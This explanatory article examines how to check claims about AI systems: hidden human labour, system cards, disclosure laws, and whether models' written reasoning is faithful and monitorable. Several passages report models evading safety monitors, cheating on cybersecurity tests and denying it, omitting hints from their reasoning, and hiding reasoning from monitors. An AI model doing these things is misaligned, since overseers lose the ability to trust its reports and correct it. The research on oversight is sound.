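Presto told investors that its "automated order completion" rate was 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. These rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out Presto's own workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere, although both phrases suggest that no human was involved.

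In the version that Presto introduced in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text, a remote worker read the text and entered the order, and software spoke the confirmation. Workers entered 100% of the orders. In January 2023, one executive complained internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work", a slight exaggeration, since the software did recognise speech. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed workers to enter about 70% of orders.

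Presto's largest customer used a different system in its restaurants, owned by a supplier called Hi Auto. For those restaurants, the SEC objected that Presto had presented Hi Auto's results as its own and hadn't independently verified them. Even if the reported rate was correct, it could have misled investors about Presto's technology.

Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that remote workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few pilot locations, and that at most of the others all orders needed them. Presto also reported an average non-intervention rate of 85%, so by then it reached 95% only at certain restaurants, even by its own generous way of counting.

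### What "95% automated" can mean

An intervention rate is the number of times people step in, divided by the number of steps, tasks, miles or hours in which they could have. The automation rate is usually the share completed without intervention. Anyone defining these rates has to specify the denominator and, as Presto's figures show, whose help counts.

Suppose a service handles 100 orders, each with 20 steps. Software does 1,900 of the 2,000 steps and people do the other 100, so 95% of the steps are automated.

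The automation rate by order depends on how those 100 human steps are spread across the orders. If people do all 20 steps of five difficult orders, the other 95 need no human help, so the service is also 95% automated by order. If every order needs a person for one step, it is 0% automated by order. If each step independently has a 5% chance of needing a person, about 36% of orders will need no human help (0.95²⁰).

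If a software step takes three seconds and a human step takes a minute, the software works for 95 minutes in total and people work for 100, so the service is only 49% automated by working time. A company that wants to know its wage bill needs this figure, while a customer who doesn't want strangers to see her orders needs the rate by order.

### Remote help for driverless cars

In 2023, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, said remote staff assisted its cars 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo. Cruise added later that year that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles.

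These figures are compatible. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to drive four to five miles, so a session would last between about 24 seconds and a minute. Cruise's cars drove unassisted at least 96% of the time. But a trip of four to five miles would include one session on average, and if the sessions came at random, only about 37% of such trips would have none. Cruise also said that its cars often started sessions proactively, so some of this help may have been unnecessary.

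Companies have since become more secretive. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how often remote staff helped the vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The trucking company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that companies don't measure these rates in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets.

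May Mobility has a point, because the help differs between companies. At most of them, remote staff can answer a question or suggest a path, and the car's software decides what to do. Tesla says in its reply that its staff can also take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Advice can still affect safety. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, although Waymo says its software can reject bad suggestions.

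Waymo has published enough to put a limit on how much human help its vehicles receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents around the clock make 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. With one agent for every 43 vehicles, people can't be secretly driving the whole fleet.

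The limit doesn't determine how many rides involve help, though. Waymo says most interactions last only seconds, so 1.8 minutes could cover several in every ride. It also says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If so, counting requests would greatly overstate the human contribution.

A rate can also be a good measure of autonomy even if it is a poor measure of safety. California used to make companies report each "disengagement", meaning any time a vehicle left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped this requirement because the count included routine and precautionary interventions, and so revealed little about safety. Someone checking a claim of autonomy would want to count the routine interventions too.

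### The experts who write training data

Even an AI system that runs without human help has learned from people. Authors, programmers and forum users wrote most of the text that language models train on, and they wrote it for other people to read. Developers also pay people to produce material specifically for training.

This paid work takes several forms. An expert may write a problem and a sample solution, and training then makes the system more likely to produce similar solutions. A grader may compare two of the system's answers, and software learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer. Or an expert may write a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and the points for each item. Another AI model can then use the rubric to mark thousands of attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. A few hours of a specialist's work can therefore influence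 a very large amount of training.

A small amount of this work can make a big difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The work has since grown into an industry. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours of work, equivalent to 2,200 people working eight-hour days. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had engaged more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models.

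Suppose a model trained on the bankers' work does well on a finance test. Without contamination, the score fairly measures its skill at such tasks, but the model may have practised on hundreds of very similar tasks. Even a held-out test, whose questions the developer never sees, can't prevent this kind of practice.

### Chollet's argument about skill and intelligence

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC puzzles, explained why this matters in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His argument has four premises:

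1. How well a system performs a task depends on the knowledge its designers built in and the practice it has had, as well as on its ability to learn.
2. Designers can supply as much built-in knowledge and practice as they can afford. In this sense they can "buy" skill.
3. Two systems can therefore have the same skill and very different abilities to learn. In the extreme case, a table that lists the right answer to every question has perfect skill and can't learn anything.
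4. Intelligence is the ability to learn, or more exactly, the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and practice into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

It follows that skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence unless the tester also accounts for the knowledge and practice behind it. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is the average over many tasks of

*GD*/(*P* + *E*)

where *GD* is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, *P* is the relevant prior knowledge and *E* is the relevant experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally unfamiliar tasks, both with *P* = 10, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other 990. The first scores ten times as high. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

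The first three premises are hard to dispute. Even Chollet's own puzzles, which he designed to need only basic knowledge such as counting and simple geometry, provide evidence for them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of a 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice examples to reach 24% on the second version of the puzzles. But the survey also describes a program with only 76,000 parameters that, without so much preparation, solved 20% to 34% of the first version's puzzles, largely by learning from each puzzle as it came.

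The fourth premise is a definition, and people can reasonably reject it. One objection is that humans also learn from others' work. A doctor spends years on textbooks and supervised cases that other people prepared, and nobody considers her less able because of it. This is a good reason not to dismiss a model's skill as fake, but it doesn't refute Chollet, who would count the doctor's education as experience too and ask how much of it she needed. A fair comparison would also have to count what people inherit through evolution and learn in childhood, which is very hard to measure.

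The source of a system's skill doesn't matter to users as long as their work stays similar to the training data. A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays cares whether the readings are right, even if the software needed a million practice images. But if the hospital buys a new kind of scanner, it will want to know whether the software can adapt after 50 images or needs another million and a new team of radiologists to label them. Expert-made data doesn't count against the claim that a system can do a task, but it weakens the inference that the system will soon do other tasks nobody has prepared it for.

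### Records that would measure each contribution

To detect hidden human operation, an outsider needs a complete log of orders that shows whether software or a person carried out each step, and when. Payroll and contractors' invoices are a useful check, because a company still has to pay the people it leaves out of the log. If the invoices cover 10,000 hours in a month with 60,000 orders, the company paid for an average of ten minutes of human work per order, and it should be able to explain what those people were doing.

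For interventions, the log should show who started each session, how long it lasted, what the person did and whether the system changed its plan as a result. It should also give the total number of trips, miles and hours, so that readers can calculate the rate per trip, mile or hour. Waymo says it already logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and in 2025 it had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme, including whether agents were assisting the vehicles or driving them remotely. An auditor with the same access could calculate intervention rates under a common definition without publishing the logs.

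To check the training data, an outsider would need an inventory of the problems, solutions and rubrics that the developer commissioned in each field, with dates, hours of paid work and the number of practice attempts graded with the rubrics. This is much more detailed than the general summaries of training data that some laws require. The outsider would also need to compare the commissioned material with the test questions to see how similar they are.

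Even a full inventory wouldn't show how much of a skill came from the experts. The most direct way to measure this is to train two copies of a model, one with the commissioned data and one without, and compare their scores. Only the developer can normally do that, and for a large model it may be expensive. An outsider can, at lower cost, measure the system's ability to learn by inventing a new task, giving the system 5, 50 and then 500 examples, and recording how quickly its score rises.

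## What developers disclose about their systems

Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs or training data, but they can read the documents it publishes, mainly model cards and system cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short sheet describing a trained model's intended uses, the data behind it and its test results. A system card also describes the safeguards and other software around the model. These documents have since grown a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, has sections on training data, use inside the company, safeguards, and biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, as well as a log of changes.

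A card is the developer's own account of its product. How far readers should trust a statement in it depends largely on whether anyone could find out if it were false.

### Statements in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 58.3 on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions. Anyone with access to Astra can rerun the test, and readers without access can still check the adjustment for answer length. Long answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, so OpenAI adds 2.99 points for every 500 characters below 2,000 and subtracts 2.99 for every 500 above. Astra's raw score was 56.9 and its answers averaged 1,760 characters, so the adjusted score should be 56.9 + 2.99 × 240/500, or 58.3, as the card reports.

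The arithmetic doesn't show that the raw score is right, though. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, after two days. Some charts said Mythos instead of Fable, and the text gave the wrong effort setting for Fable's best result on one benchmark. Both companies listed the changes openly, but anyone who copied a figure on the first day may still be quoting the wrong one.

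Checking other statements in the Astra card requires inside access. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check this, an outsider would need the tasks, the model's private reasoning and the rules for raising a flag. OpenAI also built several tests from users' conversations, which it could hardly publish without exposing the users.

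In another test, a safety monitor blocked an action the model attempted. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it built this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra couldn't have been trained on it. Only dated internal records could confirm the timing.

Some results have partial outside support. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could hijack the model. It estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't easily repeat the test, but Gray Swan could contradict OpenAI if the card misreported the results.

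The card's account of the training data is too vague to check. OpenAI says that Astra "was trained on diverse datasets" and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Almost any large collection of data could be called diverse. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* had at least named three broad sources for GPT-5.2: the public internet, outside partners, and material from users, paid trainers and researchers.

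Developers have little commercial reason to invent unflattering statements about their systems, so these deserve more trust than flattering ones. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the statement that Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, because that capability is impressive as well as alarming.

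Launch announcements tend to be harder to check than cards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations. Anyone who has the formal proof can check it by computer, but confirming the 30 hours would require a log of the run. Confirming that the migrations were otherwise infeasible would require knowing what the engineers could have done without the model, which nobody observed.

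### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

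Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into dealing with the researchers.

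The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so companies appear to have become much more secretive in a year. Some did, such as AI21 Labs, which in 2024 published the computing power and energy used in training but in 2025 did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

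But the test also became harder. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 average also includes four companies that had not been scored before. They got 14, 14, 26 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. The fall from 58 to 41 is therefore poor evidence of how much disclosure declined.

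Companies disclosed least in these areas:

| Area | What the indicators ask about | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size, languages and subjects of the training data, and outside access to it | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, where and for what | 25% |
| Compute | Computing power, hardware, energy and water used in training | 26% |
| Impact | Which products, companies and governments use the model | 29% |
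| Data acquisition | Where the training data came from and on what terms | 31% |

The results on testing matter more for checking capability claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published test scores for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to rerun the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't judge the risk of contamination.

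The Index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true. IBM received a point for stating that its model cost about $10 million, and a false figure would have earned the same point unless somebody noticed. A company can also earn some points without giving the information if it explains that a supplier holds it and names the supplier. IBM's score of 95 shows that it answers questions its rivals leave unanswered, but not that the answers are accurate or that the model is good.

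### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027. Under Article 53, the developer must keep a technical file covering the model's design, its training and testing, the origin of its data, the computing power used, and its known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must give this file on request to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, or to national authorities, but the public has no right to see it. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents about its abilities and limits.

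Developers publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template. They name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken (smaller companies can list fewer). For the total amount of text, they choose one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in it could differ in their training text by a factor of 10,000. A newspaper may learn from the summary that its website was a major source, but a novelist usually can't find out whether her book was in the data.

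The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and information, access the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

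California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer it covers must publish a report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the intended uses and restrictions. A system card can serve as this report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage). These larger developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any.

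SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risk or compliance with the plan, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only large developers face the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter it more than the penalty.

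The California law creates no new right to inspect the evidence behind a published report, so the Attorney General would have to use ordinary powers of investigation. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so that the evidence is preserved for a later case.

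Many everyday claims fall outside these rules. An inflated mathematics score in a system card probably wouldn't violate SB 53, since it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In the EU, test results belong in the technical file, so a false score in it could lead to a fine if the Commission asked for the file and found the error. Other laws may apply. For example, the SEC based its case against Presto, the drive-through company, on the company's statements to investors.

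### The case for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed description of a model's safeguards would help people defeat them. Rivals could copy the methods used to select data or train the model. Publishing test questions risks contaminating training data. A more self-interested reason is that several companies are fighting copyright lawsuits over what their models trained on, as Wan and colleagues point out.

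Security concerns can't fully explain why developers withhold information. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when they withhold other information. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, so full disclosure in that area is possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and its $10 million model probably has fewer secrets worth stealing than the most advanced models.

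Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should remain confidential, but say a company can show it to a qualified outsider, who then publishes a conclusion. Companies already share secrets on agreed terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such access can add. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before the launch. In one early version, OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology, leaving only the model's own training as a safeguard. That version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions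 with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness.

Giving an outsider confidential access addresses many of the reasons for secrecy, but it does not meet every need for information. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment need the code, and authors may want to know whether a company used their work. People without access have to trust the outsider's competence and independence instead of the developer's word.

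### Open weights

Some developers publish their model's weights (its parameters), which gives outsiders much more to work with than a system card does. They can run the model on their own computers, test it without the developer's permission and examine its internal activity. They can also keep a copy that the developer can't change, so somebody else can repeat the same test years later.

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate exactly which output they produce from a given input and still be unable to explain why the model gave that answer. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights to start, but most of their work comes after that.

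The weights also don't come with a record of the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 16 gigabytes. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens at about four bytes each, the text came to 40 terabytes, or 2,500 times the size of the model, so the model can't hold a full copy. Probes like the one OpenAI used on the SWE-bench tasks may recover only part of what a model has memorised.

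A company that offers an open model as an online service may add its own instructions and filters, or run a compressed version to save money. These changes can't be seen in the published weights, so results from testing the downloaded model may not apply to the service.

In the Index, IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish their models' weights, averaged 81 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish theirs but averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies. Only IBM released code that lets others train the model as well as run it. Stanford CRFM concludes that openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient for" it.

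The EU's AI Act also treats releasing a model openly and disclosing its training data as separate matters. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, doesn't have to prepare the technical file unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The developer still has to publish a summary of the training data.

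## Models' own accounts of their reasoning

A system card describes a model in general, so it doesn't show why the model gave a particular answer. To find out, people often ask the model to explain the answer, or they read the text it produced before answering.

A model can give a convincing explanation that is wrong about how it reached its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The user asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The professor's opinion changed the answer, but the model's explanation gives only chemistry that may sound right. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. A faithful explanation here would say that the model chose C because the professor did, even if it included no chemistry.

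### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so anything in the written reasoning can influence the answer.

An explanation given after an answer can't have influenced that answer. When a user asks "how did you get that?", the model generates new text from whatever the conversation still contains. If the software has deleted the written reasoning, as ARC Prize's standard harness did after every turn, the model can only give a plausible guess. Later accounts can also be false when the truth would reflect badly on the model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, caught all five models it tested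 cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

Training may encourage explanations that sound good. A reward model, which is software that learns graders' preferences, would probably score the four sentences of chemistry higher than an admission of copying. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found some evidence that reward models make explanations less faithful.

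### The hint experiment

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what produced the answer, which they usually don't. They get around this by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a recent version of the experiment:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B.
2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, say C, and asks the question again with a hint that points to C.
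3. If the model now answers C, the researcher counts the hint as having changed the answer. All other cases are dropped, including those where the model stayed with B or moved to D.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the written reasoning in the remaining cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint, divided by the number where the hint changed the answer.

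The selection in step 3 is essential because a model that stays with B may have ignored the hint, and then it has nothing to acknowledge. If the model switches to a wrong option that the researcher chose at random, the hint is by far the most likely reason.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best-known use of this method is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six types of hint: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern in the options, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a clue about how the grading software worked, and an answer obtained without authorisation.

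Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of honesty. Training the models to answer correctly raised these rates a little before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

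Those models are now old. In March 2026, Young published results from testing 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint but wording them more explicitly. Faithfulness rates averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

Young judged the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table leaves out the visual hint, which rarely changed an answer.

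| What the hint said | Hinted runs where the answer changed to match | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
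| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The models evidently mentioned it almost every time, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't rely on it. A model might mention what the professor thinks, then present a chemistry argument as if that argument had determined its answer. This is unfaithful in the strict sense, but the mention still alerts an attentive reader that the professor's opinion may have influenced the answer.

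The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude as the judge and first with the other method, although Young writes that the ranking is stable.

Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so some of the hints they didn't acknowledge may not have influenced them. If 6% of answers would change anyway after a slight change in wording, and these changes were spread evenly across the other three options, 2% of runs would match the hint by chance. This would hardly affect the result for the stolen answer key, which changed 54% of answers. For the hint about the model's earlier answer, chance matches would make up nearly a fifth of the cases, and removing them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 43%, still the lowest in the column.

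DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate varied widely between experiments, from 39% in Anthropic's study to 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap with Anthropic's figure. A faithfulness rate is therefore specific to the model, kind of hint and judge used, and none of these figures can be applied to a newer commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra.

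One comparison within a single study is more robust. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's ordinary model, which hadn't had the same reasoning training, described the hint's influence 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

Readers who see only the final answer miss most of the acknowledgements. Young's rough keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the instructions asked the models only to select one option and a short reply has no obvious place for an acknowledgement. But the gap matters for commercial products that show users only the answer, or the answer and a summary of the reasoning.

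### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can use a hint with almost no reasoning. How much difficult reasoning it can do without writing any of it down is a separate question.

AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers much faster.

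AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several properties that had made it possible to follow what AI systems are doing and that are now weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

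A study by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, published three weeks earlier, looked for the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls, and with some changes to the model's architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token of a text with *N* tokens, then

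perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity during the main phase of training because models that predict text better tend to be more capable overall. Hidden reasoning therefore grows with ordinary progress, even if nobody intends it. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning, but they expect reading it to become less informative as models improve.

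This finding is more believable because OpenAI has little to gain from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote both the study and a 2025 paper that argued for reading models' reasoning.

Older models could do some of this too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models by making them answer immediately, with no working. It then repeated the test with meaningless filler before the answer, such as a list of animal names that was the same for every question. Many models scored higher with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points, on tasks such as multiplying two four-digit numbers.

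Filler may improve a model's answers partly because each extra token gives the model more computation to use on the question, but this can't explain all of the gain. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from accessing information in the question, so it must have helped there in some other way, perhaps by shifting the model's attention. No filler did as well as real written reasoning.

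### When a problem is too hard to do without writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki helped write, makes the main opposing argument. It presents written reasoning as imperfect evidence that still offers an unusual chance to see what a model is doing. In Baherwani and colleagues' summary of the argument, reasoning may be unfaithful on simple tasks, but complex problems often require a model to put its reasoning into text.

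This follows from how these models work. To produce a token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers (94 in Qwen3-235B). If a calculation needs several hundred steps, each depending on the one before, and a layer can do only a step or two, the calculation won't fit into one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which it then reads in at the first layer like any other text. The written text serves as memory, and a reader can see what it contains. Filler can't store results because its words are fixed in advance, so it should help mainly with work that the model can do in parallel.

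Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is part of its computation by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the models' reliance on the text varied a great deal from task to task. OpenAI's experiment with the two memory settings showed that memory also mattered on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

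The hint experiments don't refute the argument, because copying a professor's answer is easy and the argument applies only to hard tasks. AISI's result is a more serious challenge. The logic still holds, since some problems must still be too long for one pass, but the result shows that the limit is higher than it seemed. Astra doesn't need to write anything down to solve a 20-minute competition problem, though a year ago a reader could reasonably have assumed that a model would. Students' time is also a poor guide to which problems require written reasoning, because a problem that takes a person 40 minutes may need few sequential steps if the model recalls a useful theorem or tries many approaches at once.

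Research problems probably still require written reasoning. Astra's two solutions in FrontierMath Erdős took hours, and the text very likely contained at least some of the essential steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful for behaviour that takes long reasoning. But the text may have larger gaps than before. OpenAI, as quoted in The Stack, describes Astra's written reasoning as shorter and often missing the evidence that a monitor needs.

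The argument is also limited to the parts of the work that take a lot of computation, and better models don't change this. People checking a capability claim often want to know about something that takes little computation, such as whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it from the format of the question. A model may have to write out ten pages of algebra without needing to write that it recognised the problem.

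### What a mention and a silence are worth

A specific mention of a remembered detail can be strong evidence, especially if the reader can check it elsewhere, as with GPT-5.2's remark about the Django parameter. The mention doesn't prove that the detail decided the answer, but it identifies something an investigator can remove or change before running the model again. Written reasoning can also reveal that a model looked up the solution, misread the question or got the right number from two errors that cancelled out.

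Silence is much weaker evidence, and the faithfulness rate shows how weak. Let π be the chance, before anyone reads the reasoning, that the answer came from a suspected source, such as a leaked answer key. Let *f* be the rate at which the model acknowledges such a source when it has used one. If the model never mentions a source it didn't use, the chance that it used the source despite saying nothing is

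π(1 − *f*)/(1 − π*f*)

Suppose the investigator's suspicion starts at 50%. If *f* is 69.7%, Young's average, the model's silence lowers her suspicion to 23%. If *f* is 25%, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, silence lowers it only to 43%, and if *f* is 2%, silence hardly changes it. In practice she doesn't know *f*, because nobody has measured it for her model and her kind of source.

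The rate may also depend on what the model has been told. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Evidence from a model's internal computations can also contradict its account, but getting that evidence requires access to the computations.

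A model's new proof may be adapted from an earlier paper even if the model's written reasoning never mentions one. Several of the First Proof solutions were adapted from earlier papers.

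## Inspecting a model's internal workings

Researchers can examine the calculations behind a model's answer to find out what produced it, without relying on the model's own account. If they have the weights, they can record every number the model computes, but they then have to work out what the numbers mean.

### Activations and features

A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, unlike its parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, represents each token as a list of 2,304 numbers and updates the list at each of its 26 layers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about six million activations, not counting the steps inside each layer.

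Most of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, mean little individually. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron, or unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as French text.

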